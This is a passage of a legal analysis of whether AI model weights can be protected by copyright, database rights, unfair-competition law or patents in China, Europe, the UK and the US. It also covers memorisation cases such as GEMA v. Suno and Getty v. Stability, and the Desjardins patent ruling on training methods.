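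Like this dataset, weights are costly to produce, openly available and hard to fit into copyright, which are the features that mattered to the court. Moonshot AI could therefore use the decision against a Chinese competitor that hosts Kimi K3 in breach of its licence. It would still have to show that the breach harmed its business, which should be possible against a rival that sells the same service. Liao doubts, however, that Article 2 covers academic researchers or companies in unrelated markets. Courts may also be reluctant to extend it. The casebook warns against stretching the clause and says that courts should accept similarities that result from studying public technology or making lawful improvements.

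China's legislature has since amended the statute to prohibit businesses from taking other companies' data by improper means, including circumventing technical protections. The amendment might have helped Douyin, but a published weights file has no such protections to circumvent.

The Douyin judgment may be more useful to companies that build on released models than to those that release them. The courts did not accept Yiruike's defence that Douyin's model derived from an open-source one. A company that fine-tunes a permissively licensed model and keeps the result private could rely on the same reasoning to protect it. Liao goes further and proposes a ten-year exclusive right in weights, with an exception for reverse engineering for research, evaluation and safety testing. The right would cover copying the weights but not distillation.

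### European copyright

Copyright in weights is hard to establish in Europe for much the same reason as in the United States. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that the author made free and creative choices. In *Football Dataco v. Yahoo* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that labour and skill, however great, cannot make a database original unless they also express creativity. As in the United States, therefore, the cost of training a model does not help show that its weights are original.

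The European software rules protect a computer program in any form, including object code, but they are hard to apply to weights. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, argues that one obstacle is the lack of an author and a greater one is the function of weights. In the *BSA* case (2010), the Court of Justice held that the parts of a program are not original where their technical function dictates their expression. The post treats each weight as an instruction that only one number can express. This overlooks that a model can be arranged in many equivalent ways, though no engineer chooses creatively among them.

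European law also gives developers little control over the software around the weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* summarises *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), in which the Court of Justice held that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality or the format of its data files. Lawful users may study and test the program to work out the ideas behind it. Engineers can therefore write their own inference code for a developer's weights.

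### The European database right

The European Union's Database Directive of 1996 created a separate right for people who make a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The right does not require originality or a human author. It lasts 15 years and forbids others to extract or reuse a substantial part of the contents. If weights qualified, the right would benefit developers because, unlike a contract, it would bind everyone who copied the file.

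A database is a collection of independent elements, arranged systematically or methodically, that people can access individually. Weights easily meet the access requirement, since a program can fetch the weight in any row and column of any layer, but their independence is harder to establish. The Court of Justice treats an element as independent only if it can be separated from the collection without losing its informative value. In *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015), it held that the geographical information in a printed map can meet this test, even though a publisher who extracts it may use it differently from the map's usual readers. Wolters Kluwer's post argues that weights could therefore qualify if some third party finds them valuable.

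The comparison with a map seems weak. Coordinates taken from a map still show where a church is, but a single weight means nothing without the rest of the model. Consider a small part of a network that multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second weight $a$. For any positive number $c$,

$$a \cdot \max(0,\, wx) = \frac{a}{c} \cdot \max(0,\, cwx)$$

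If an engineer made $w$ a thousand times larger and $a$ a thousand times smaller, the output would stay the same, so the value of $w$ alone carries no fixed information. People value whole models, but that does not make the individual numbers independent.

Developers would also have to show the right kind of investment. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the organiser of British horse racing tried to stop a bookmaker from using its lists of runners. The Court of Justice held that the right protects investment in finding and collecting existing material, not in creating new material. The organiser had created the lists by deciding which horses would run, so that cost did not count. Training also seems to create weights rather than collect them, so its cost would probably not count either.

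Wolters Kluwer's post offers two replies. The first is that the numbers already exist and training merely collects them, but by that reasoning the organiser had only collected the names of existing horses. The second, which is better, is that the weights represent information from the training data, so training is an investment in structuring and presenting that information. A court would then have to accept that the weights present the original data even though nobody can look it up in them. Spending on tests is unlikely to count as verification, because tests measure how the whole model behaves, not whether each number is accurate.

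Even a developer that overcame these objections could use the right only if it was based in the European Union. Mistral, a French company, might qualify, but DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meta would not, and the Swiss consortium that published the country's national model probably would not either. Under the Court of Justice's decision in *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), a developer would also have to show that the copying threatened its chance of recovering its investment, which could be difficult for a company that gives its weights away.

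Some scholars want new legislation. Shao Yongle (邵永乐, 2025), in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, reports that European academics favour giving developers an exclusive right, both to protect their investment and to encourage open releases. Shao recommends that China define developers' rights and their limits in a future AI law.

### Works without an author in the United Kingdom

British law allows copyright in computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, meaning those a computer generates without a human author, so the objection that nobody wrote the weights does not by itself rule out copyright. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made.

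The author of a model trained from scratch would most likely be the developer, which chose the data and training method and paid for the training run. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), a judge decided that the author of a video game's images was the programmer who had devised the rules for generating them, not the player whose actions determined which ones appeared. A company that only rented out the processors for training would have a weaker claim than the developer. Someone else who fine-tuned the model could claim the changes but not the original weights.

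Weights would also have to be a literary work, and they may qualify. The Act counts computer programs and tables as literary works, and it defines writing to include any notation or code. In *Comptroller-General v. Emotional Perception AI* (2024), the Court of Appeal described the weights of a neural network as a computer program. That was a patent case under a different statute, but a developer could cite it.

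Originality is the main difficulty. British courts inherited the European test, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and the Court of Appeal applied it in *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), a dispute over software displays. A work with no human author can hardly meet that test, so applying it strictly would leave section 9(3) with almost nothing to protect. Judges usually avoid interpretations that leave a statute without effect, so one might accept a looser test for computer-generated works. There is almost no case law from which to predict how a court would rule.

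Parliament may settle the question by repealing section 9(3). The British government decided to keep the provision in 2022 after a public consultation, but in December 2024 it opened another consultation and proposed abolishing the protection unless there was evidence that it encouraged creativity. Parliament does not appear to have repealed it by late 2026, so developers can probably still rely on it. After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom also kept its own version of the database right, which has a residence requirement too and raises the same problems with independent elements and investment.

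### Enforcing a licence over the same file

If a company downloaded the weights of Kimi K3 and sold access to the model in breach of Moonshot AI's licence, Moonshot AI's options would depend on where the company copied and ran the weights.

| Place | Best claim apart from contract | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Copyright | No human author |
| European Union | Copyright, because Moonshot AI is not eligible for the database right | No creative choice of the numbers |
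| United Kingdom | Copyright in a computer-generated work | Doubtful originality and possible repeal |
| China | Unfair competition under Article 2 | Must show harm to its business |

Moonshot AI could also sue the company for breach of contract in all four places if the company had accepted the licence. Its position looks strongest in China, where courts have protected a model and an openly published dataset. DeepSeek would have much less to enforce anywhere because its licence is permissive.

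A company that hosts a model can partly choose which country's law it is subject to by choosing where to put its servers. A company with servers in the United States can sell access to customers in London, who receive the model's answers but no copy of the weights. British copyright would give Moonshot AI little help against that company, even if a British court were certain to recognise copyright in the weights.

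## Other people's works inside the weights

People whose works are in a model's training data may have rights in its weights even if the developer has none. Models sometimes memorise training material, storing it in the weights in a form they can reproduce. A copy of the weights file might then also be a copy of someone's novel or song. A German court accepted this argument for six songs in July 2026. An English court had rejected a related claim about photographs in November 2025, and American courts have not settled the question. The answer matters most to developers that publish weights, since they cannot recall the published copies.

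### How researchers measure memorisation

Anyone who has a language model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to continue a passage exactly as its author did. If $x$ is the opening of the passage and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens that follow it in the book, the probability is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the continuation is 50 tokens long. In ordinary prose many words could come next, and a model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.3 would reproduce the passage with a probability of about $10^{-26}$. At 0.99 per token, the probability would be about 0.6. A model that scores this high has almost certainly stored the passage, unless the passage is predictable for some other reason, such as being a list of the months.

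Franceschelli and colleagues tried a small version of this test on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Noam Chomsky made up in 1957 as an example of a grammatical sentence without meaning. After the first word, Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". Each remaining word got a probability above 0.9. Nothing about English makes those words likely, so the model must have learned the sentence itself.

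Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied a technique based on such probabilities to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the book's first few words, the model could produce nearly the whole text almost verbatim, without random sampling.

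As developers often point out, a model is far too small to contain all its training data, but it could still contain a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 1.1 trillion bits. The first Harry Potter book is roughly 100,000 tokens long. At 17 bits per token, it would take up 1.7 million bits uncompressed, which is less than two millionths of the model's capacity.

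Memorisation is more common in large models, and researchers think its main cause is that the same material appears many times in the training data. Famous works are therefore most at risk. Memorisation also varies so much between books that an author who wants to sue needs evidence about their own book.

Pictures and music need a looser test than text, because a model can produce a recognisable song without matching the recording exactly. Researchers compare melody, rhythm and harmony automatically and also ask people to listen.

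### Six songs and 338 prompts

In *GEMA v. Suno*, Munich Regional Court I (2026) had to decide whether a music generator contained six songs from its training data. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers. Suno is an American company whose service turns a text prompt into two finished recordings. Suno had trained its models on millions of recordings and did not dispute that these included the six songs. GEMA sued only over the compositions, not the lyrics or original recordings.

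GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted versions 3.5 and 4 of the model with each song's title and original lyrics, plus a musical style. They did not specify the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Times entered |
|---|---|---|
| Atemlos durch die Nacht | Schlager (German pop) | 176 |
| Big in Japan | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
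| Daddy Cool | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| Forever Young | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| Rasputin | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| Mambo No. 5 (refrain only) | Latino pop | 4 |

GEMA then submitted the recording of each song that showed the copying most clearly. The judges listened to all of them in court, compared the scores and found every song recognisable. The generated version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", for example, had the same tempo, key and sequence of sections as the original and a nearly identical melody in the refrain.

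Suno blamed the prompts for the matches, arguing that the lyrics in them fix the number of syllables and the stresses, which shape the rhythm and even the melody. The court replied that the same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance song, and that nothing in them determines the sequence of notes. It ruled out coincidence because the matches were too long and complex. It also refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on whether the model had stored the songs, because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation.

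The court's conclusion seems right, though the evidence is stronger for some songs than for others. Repeating a prompt doesn't change the weights, so it cannot add a melody to the model. But a chance resemblance is more likely in the best of 176 recordings than in the best of four, and GEMA never gave the court the other recordings of these songs. The lyrics may also have helped the model retrieve the right song, but that would not help Suno much, because a model can only retrieve a melody it has stored. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the finding that the prompts were simple and open-ended is likely to be a focus of any appeal.

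### Why the court treated the weights as copies

German copyright law, which follows a European directive, gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner and in any form". A reproduction is a physical fixation of the work that allows people to perceive it, directly or with technical help. The court held that Suno's models met this definition because the songs were fixed in the parameters, which were stored on servers, and users could hear them by entering a prompt.

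Suno argued that its parameters held only statistical patterns and musical rules, and that nobody could point to the part of the file that contained a song. The court relied on the comparison with an MP3 file and added one with a type of JPEG that scatters the picture's information through the file. It did not matter to the court that no single parameter meant anything alone.

Suno also relied on a decision in which the Court of Justice of the European Union refused copyright in the taste of a spreadable cheese because nobody could identify the taste precisely and objectively. Suno argued that a copy must be identifiable in the same way. The Munich court answered that this requirement applies to works, not to copies of them, and that music clearly meets it.

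The comparison with an MP3 is limited because a music player needs no information about the song, whereas a model needs a prompt, and a long enough prompt could supply the work itself. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, the result doesn't show whether the weights contain the poem. One way to tell whether a text came from the weights or the prompt is to compare its length with that of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it, a measure that Franceschelli and colleagues credit to Schwarzschild and others. If a few words make the model produce a whole novel, the prompt cannot have supplied it. GEMA's prompts were long, but they contained words, so they could not have supplied the notes GEMA was suing over.

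The court said that weights can be a copy even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. This is especially important for open-weight releases because everyone who downloads published weights has that access, which Suno's users never had.

### The servers in Germany

Suno had trained its models in the United States, but it used an outside company's servers in Germany to give German users quick responses. The models stored on those servers were therefore copies made in Germany, and German law applied to them.

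Suno told the court after the hearing that it no longer kept any weights on German servers. The statement came too late for the court to consider, and it would not have been enough anyway. Under German law, a company that has infringed once normally has to give a binding promise, backed by a penalty, before a court will accept that there is no risk of repetition.

### The exception for text and data mining

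European law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically to obtain information such as patterns and trends. Right holders can opt out. An appeal court in Hamburg held in December 2025 that this exception applies to AI training. The Munich court agreed, but only for the copies a developer makes while preparing its training data.

The court treated copies in the finished model differently. Copies in a training dataset exist so that a computer can analyse them, and the analysis extracts only information, which copyright doesn't protect. A song stored in the weights remains after the analysis, serves no further analysis, and competes with the original, so the exception did not cover it. The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy, since composers would then lose income without compensation.

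Suno could not have used the exception in any case, because it applies only to works the developer accessed lawfully. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube with software that defeated the "rolling cipher", which hides the address of the underlying file to prevent downloads.

The ruling could affect developers well beyond Suno, because the court said that if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. The court also rejected the argument that a developer satisfies copyright law by following the European Union's AI Act, which requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Those duties help right holders enforce their rights but do not replace a licence.

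### Fair use in a Munich courtroom

GEMA also sued over the copies Suno made in the United States during training. A German rule allows collecting societies to bring all their claims against one infringer in the same court, and the court held that the rule included claims about infringements abroad. It then applied American law to those claims.

Suno's defence was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. The Munich court decided all four against Suno. The generated songs served the same purpose as the originals, and Suno was running a business. Songs are highly creative works, Suno had copied them whole, and listeners could use the generated versions as substitutes. The court also counted Suno's method of downloading against the company.

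The court did not decide whether the weights themselves are copies under American law, because GEMA's American claim concerned only the copies made for training.

### The orders and the appeals

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in the parameters of models in Germany, and communicating them to the German public through its service or its recordings. Each violation could cost Suno up to €250,000. For four of the six songs, Suno also has to disclose its income from the infringements and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated. GEMA may publish the result in a national newspaper at Suno's expense once the judgment is final.

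The judgment was still open to appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). GEMA could already enforce most of it by providing security, set at €150,000 for each main prohibition. The part covering the United States may be hard to enforce, since a German court cannot carry out its orders there. Within two weeks of the judgment, Suno announced a licensing deal with the German music company BMG.

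The same court had reached a similar result in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple questions. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the parameters contained reproductions of them. OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, so a higher court may decide the question in that case first.

The Court of Justice could also settle parts of this question for the whole European Union in the pending case *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's claim over Google's chatbot. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright. Liability for responses is a narrower question than whether the weights are copies, but a ruling on reproduction could affect both.

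### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer, Stability AI, had published the weights. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued over the use of its library in training. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability did not deny copying the photographs but said it had done so outside the United Kingdom. Getty could not prove otherwise and dropped the training claim near the end of the trial. It also dropped its copyright claim over the generated images after Stability agreed to block the prompts that had produced them.

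Getty's remaining claim was about the model itself. British law forbids anyone from importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe it is one. According to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*, Getty argued that the weights were a transformed version of its photographs. Stability replied that the weights recorded statistical relationships and that nobody could turn them back into the photographs.

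On 4 November 2025, the High Court decided for Stability. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file. But according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, it must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion never had.

This decision may differ from the German ones, with which it is often contrasted, more because of the facts than the law. The Munich court found that Suno's model had stored the six songs. The High Court's case involved a model that, on the evidence before it, stored none of Getty's pictures, so the court did not have to decide what would happen if a model could reproduce a particular photograph almost exactly. An English judge might well say that such a model "stores" the photograph, and the ruling that a file can be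 an infringing copy would then help the photographer.

The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. It does not appear to have ruled yet.

### The position in the United States

In the pre-publication version of its report on AI training, released in May 2025, the United States Copyright Office took the view that weights can infringe the reproduction right if the model has memorised a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. People who later copy the weights could then be infringing too, even if they had no part in the training. As Munich Regional Court I quotes the argument, weights are fixed because they do not change unless someone trains them further, and software can generate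 the memorised works from them. An MP3 file counts as a copy of a song under the same test.

Court rulings so far differ on whether weights are copies of the works used in training. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Llama. In November 2023, the judge dismissed their claim that the models were adaptations of the books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another judge in the same federal district let artists go ahead with a claim that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their pictures. That preliminary ruling did not establish that the claim was correct.

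The two best-known decisions on training, both from June 2025, went largely in the developers' favour. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. The parties settled the piracy claims, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found that Meta's training was fair use because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence that it harmed the market for their books.

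Both judges relied on the fact that the models had not reproduced much of the books. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege otherwise. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The *Kadrey* judge added that a model able to generate significant portions of the books would threaten their market.

Cooper and colleagues show that at least one Llama model can do this with at least one famous book. Their findings suggest that the copyright owner of a heavily memorised book would have a much stronger case against Meta than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had. The findings do not undermine that ruling, which concerned other books. A court could also accept that training was fair use and still find that publishing a file containing the whole book was not, since American courts assess each use separately.

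### Hosted models and published weights

If a court decides that a model contains a protected novel, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can block prompts, as Stability did, or check the model's answers for passages from the novel. It can also move the weights to another country or replace the model. These filters would not remove the novel from the weights, so under the Munich court's reasoning they would not end the infringement in Germany. But the developer controls every copy of the weights and can delete them all.

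A developer that has published the weights can take down its own download page and release a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies other people have already made or stop them from sharing the file. If the weights contain the novel, every download creates another copy of it in the country where the recipient's computer is located. Fine-tuned versions may contain it too, unless the further training has overwritten it.

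Publishing the weights also makes infringement easier to prove. GEMA had to try 338 prompts on Suno's service and ask the court to draw conclusions from the results. A publisher with an open model's weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to every passage in its catalogue, without filters and without the developer's permission. Closed models may have memorised just as much, but outsiders cannot check them as thoroughly.

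Reliable extraction could give right holders a claim that GEMA lost. The Munich court rejected GEMA's argument that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who might need 176 attempts cannot get a song at a time of their choosing. GEMA won instead on a more general right of communication to the public. A model that produces a whole book from its first few words comes much closer to making that book available on demand.

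A developer can reduce these risks before release by removing duplicates from the training data and testing the model on well-known works. At that stage, it can still fix any problems it finds.

### Who could be liable

The developer is the most obvious defendant because it chose the training data, made the copies for training and uploaded the weights. The Munich court held Suno responsible even for recordings that users had requested, because Suno's choices about data, architecture and training had caused the memorisation. That reasoning is harder to apply to an open-weight developer, which may have no connection with the company running its model, whereas Suno ran the model that produced the recordings. A claim over the weights file avoids this problem because the developer itself copied and distributed the file.

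Sites that store weights for other people have better defences. European law protects a hosting service from damages over its users' files if it doesn't know they are illegal and removes them promptly once it does. Suno failed to get this protection because the recordings were its own content. A site that merely stores weights uploaded by developers is closer to the kind of service the rule was meant to protect. The protection would weaken after a right holder sent the site convincing evidence that a particular file contained a book. American law has a similar system of notices and removal.

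A company that runs a downloaded model and sells access to it would find this defence harder to use. It chose the model, copied the weights onto its own machines and gives customers access to whatever the model contains. It could argue that it had no part in the memorisation, whereas the Munich court stressed Suno's part in it when holding Suno liable. That argument might help against claims about the model's answers, but not against claims about the company's own copy of the weights.

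People who download weights for their own use are also at risk, because copying can infringe copyright even if they don't know that the file contains a protected work. In Germany, a court can order them to stop without finding that they were at fault, though damages require at least negligence. The Munich court held that Suno should have known about memorisation because researchers had published on it in 2021. A large company that downloads a model after a study has identified the books inside it would struggle to argue that it didn't know. Right holders are less likely to pursue hobbyists, who are hard to find and have little money.

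Downloaders also have less contractual protection than customers of closed models. The law firm Reed Smith points out that many closed providers promise to cover a customer's costs if the model's output leads to an infringement claim, usually provided the customer keeps the provider's filters on. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and the modified MIT licence for Kimi K3, typically exclude all such liability. Downloaders get whatever filters come with the model, and fine-tuning can remove them, even unintentionally.

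### Denying the works and claiming the weights

These disputes put developers in an awkward position if they also claim copyright in their weights. Meta's takedown notices over the first Llama model implied that the weights were a protected work. Later in 2023, Meta persuaded the judge in *Kadrey* to dismiss the claim that Llama was an adaptation of the plaintiffs' books.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Meta could say that the weights contain its engineers' expression and none of the authors'. But the usual argument that weights do not contain books is that they record only statistical patterns in language, and copyright does not protect such patterns, whoever discovers them. A developer that defeats an author's claim with this argument will probably face the same argument when it sues someone who downloaded its weights.

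## Whether a training method can be patented

Unlike copyright, a patent could stop a laboratory from using another laboratory's training method even in code it wrote itself. The patent offices of the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and China all accept that some training methods can be patented, but they differ on which ones. The United States office has probably been the most permissive since September 2025, when it accepted a claim to a method that improves how a model learns. American courts do not have to follow the office, and they do not appear to have ruled on such a claim yet.

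That claim came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the dispute over it is called *Ex parte Desjardins* after the first inventor listed on the application.

### Learning a second task without losing the first

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training on a new task overwrites weights that the model needs for an old one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) described a remedy, elastic weight consolidation, which makes those weights harder to change.

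Suppose a model has learned task A from data $D_A$ and now has to learn task B from data $D_B$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights $\theta$ given all the data satisfies

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

Everything that task A can contribute is in the term $p(\theta \mid D_A)$, the posterior distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the value $\theta^*_{A,i}$ that the weight had after task A. If the curve is narrow, small changes to the weight would damage performance on task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, so the model trains on task B by minimising

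$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(F_1 d_1^2 + F_2 d_2^2 + \dots + F_n d_n^2\right)$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $n$ is the number of weights, $d_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ has moved from $\theta^*_{A,i}$, $F_i$ measures how important that weight was to task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 100, but only 0.00005 if its importance is 0.01. Training therefore makes most of its changes to weights that task A hardly used.

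Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Ordinary training on the second task ruined performance on the first. Protecting every weight equally left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With their method, the network performed well on both. They also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, its total score stayed below 1, where the maximum of 10 means at least human level at every game. With their method, it learned to play several of the games.

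DeepMind's main claim follows the same procedure in more general words.

| Step in the claim | Counterpart in the formula |
|---|---|
| Start with a model trained on a first task | $\theta^*_A$ |
| Compute an approximate posterior distribution over the parameters | The bell curves |
| Use it to give each parameter a measure of importance | $F_i$ |
| Obtain training data for a second task | $D_B$ |
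| Adjust the parameters using an objective with a penalty based on importance | Minimising $L(\theta)$ |

The claim doesn't mention bell curves or this particular penalty, so it would cover other versions of the method. Its wording would not cover a rival method that measured importance without approximating a probability distribution.

### The two steps of the *Alice* test

The United States Patent Act allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. A training method is a process, so it meets this requirement. But the Supreme Court has long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas from patenting, and mathematics counts as an abstract idea.

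In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as an intermediary to make sure that both sides of a financial deal pay. Its test has two steps:

1. Is the claim as a whole "directed to" an abstract idea? If not, it is eligible.
2. If so, does the claim add an "inventive concept", meaning something significantly more than the idea itself? Telling people to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

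Patent Office examiners take the first step in two parts, asking whether the claim recites an abstract idea and, if it does, whether the rest of the claim integrates that idea into a practical application, for example by improving how a computer works.

Every training method involves calculation, so the answer to the examiner's first question is nearly always yes, and the argument is usually about the second. Older Supreme Court cases give some support to both sides. In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Court refused a patent on a formula for updating an alarm limit during a chemical process. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), it allowed a patent on a method of curing rubber that used a formula to calculate when to open the press. A training method resembles the one in *Flook* because it uses a formula to update numbers, but it also resembles the one in *Diehr* if the model counts as technology that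 the formula helps to build.

### How the Patent Office reversed itself

DeepMind's case, *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), reached the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the Patent Office's internal tribunal, because an examiner had found the method obvious. In March 2025, a three-judge panel upheld that finding by a majority and, on its own initiative, raised the question of whether the method was eligible for a patent. The panel treated all the claimed steps as mathematical calculations that adjust parameter values, and compared them to the method in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), which converted numbers from one binary format to another. It thought the computers and storage devices in DeepMind's other claims added nothing because they were ordinary.

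DeepMind asked for a rehearing, arguing that its method solved a technical problem, catastrophic forgetting, and saved storage because one set of parameters could serve several tasks. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board refused in July, replying that a new abstract idea is still an abstract idea and that repeatedly adjusting a model is part of all machine learning.

In September, the USPTO Appeals Review Panel overturned the eligibility ruling in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025). The agency's director, John Squires, sat on the three-member panel and wrote its decision. He accepted that the claim recites a mathematical calculation, but he called the step of adjusting the parameters to do well on the second task while protecting performance on the first an "improvement to how the machine learning model itself operates". He relied on *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit, the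 appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld claims to a new kind of database table, reasoning that software can improve a computer just as hardware can.

The weak point in Squires' reasoning is that the step he chose mostly describes a result. The claim obtains that result by adding a penalty to the loss, which is also mathematics. Someone who agreed with the original panel could argue that the improvement lies entirely within the calculation. The Federal Circuit reasoned this way in *SAP v. InvestPic* (2018), where it refused patents on a statistical analysis of investments, however innovative the statistics.

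Squires has a reasonable answer, since all software consists of calculation and the panel's approach would leave *Enfish* with little effect. The two kinds of calculation also differ, because the investment method produced better information about markets, while DeepMind's method produces a model that can do more with the same storage. Whether that difference is enough depends on whether a judge sees a trained model as a machine part or as a set of numbers.

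DeepMind did not obtain a patent from this decision, because Squires left the finding of obviousness in place. The original panel had based that finding on five earlier documents taken together, including a paper from 2000 on catastrophic forgetting and a 2014 patent application that described computing a posterior distribution over a model's parameters. Squires thought that novelty, obviousness and adequate disclosure were the right tools for limiting AI patents. This case is an example, since the method passed the eligibility test but failed on obviousness.

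### The guidance that followed

On 4 November 2025, the Patent Office designated the decision precedential. Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* (2025) explains that the decision now binds examiners and the Board in cases with similar facts or issues.

A month later, Deputy Commissioner Charles Kim set out the consequences for examiners in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), a memorandum amending their manual. Kim told them to check that the application explains the improvement in enough detail for a skilled engineer to recognise it, rather than just stating that the method works better. The claim must also include the steps that produce the improvement. Examiners should not dismiss parts of a claim as generic computer components without considering whether they solve a technical problem.

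The Board soon applied *Desjardins* beyond training methods. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses § 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* reports that on 30 December 2025 the Board allowed claims to business methods that use AI in *Ex parte Carmody*. That use of *Desjardins* is harder to reconcile with recent court decisions.

### *Recentive* and the court decisions of 2026

In April 2025, while *Desjardins* was before the Board, the Federal Circuit decided *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive owned four patents on using machine learning to plan television broadcasts. Mondaq's *Not A Categorical Ban* notes that one patent described a method that worked with "any suitable machine learning technology", from decision trees to neural networks. Recentive conceded that people had planned broadcasts before computers existed.

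The court held that the patents failed both steps of *Alice* because they applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data. Doing a human task faster did not make them eligible, and neither did requiring the model to train repeatedly or update itself, since any machine learning system does that. But the court limited its ruling to patents that disclose no improvement to the machine learning models, and said the field might well produce eligible inventions. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in December 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

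The Federal Circuit applied *Recentive* at least twice in 2026. In *Rensselaer v. Amazon*, it rejected a patent on answering questions in ordinary language by searching a database that included information about earlier cases. The owners argued that the database was unconventional, but the court replied that adding new content to a database does not make a claim to it less abstract, as Mondaq's *Natural Language Processing Patent Invalidated As Subject Matter Ineligible* explains.

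In July, the court decided *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, about software that checks a patient's own photographs to see whether an orthodontic aligner fits. One claim required the software to train on more than 1,000 labelled images of teeth. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the court saw this as a conventional part of machine learning, not a technological improvement. The patents also listed well-known networks from Google and Microsoft that would do the job, which weakened their case.

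Neither decision is binding precedent, and neither directly tests *Desjardins*. The patents in those cases covered uses of machine learning, whereas DeepMind claimed a change to the training procedure. *McRO v. Bandai* (2016) may be the closer comparison. There, the Federal Circuit upheld a method of animating characters' lips because the claims specified the rules that produced the result. DeepMind's claim similarly specifies how to calculate importance and where to use it. A claim to "training a model so that it does not forget" would be much weaker.

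The patent lawyer Kiklis (2026) writes in *USPTO-Fed. Circ. Split Complicates Machine Learning Patents* that the Patent Office and the Federal Circuit give completely different answers on whether machine learning can be patented. This seems too strong for new training methods, because *Recentive* left open the possibility of patenting them. It is more accurate for business methods such as those in *Carmody*.

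### Why the Patent Office's view does not bind courts

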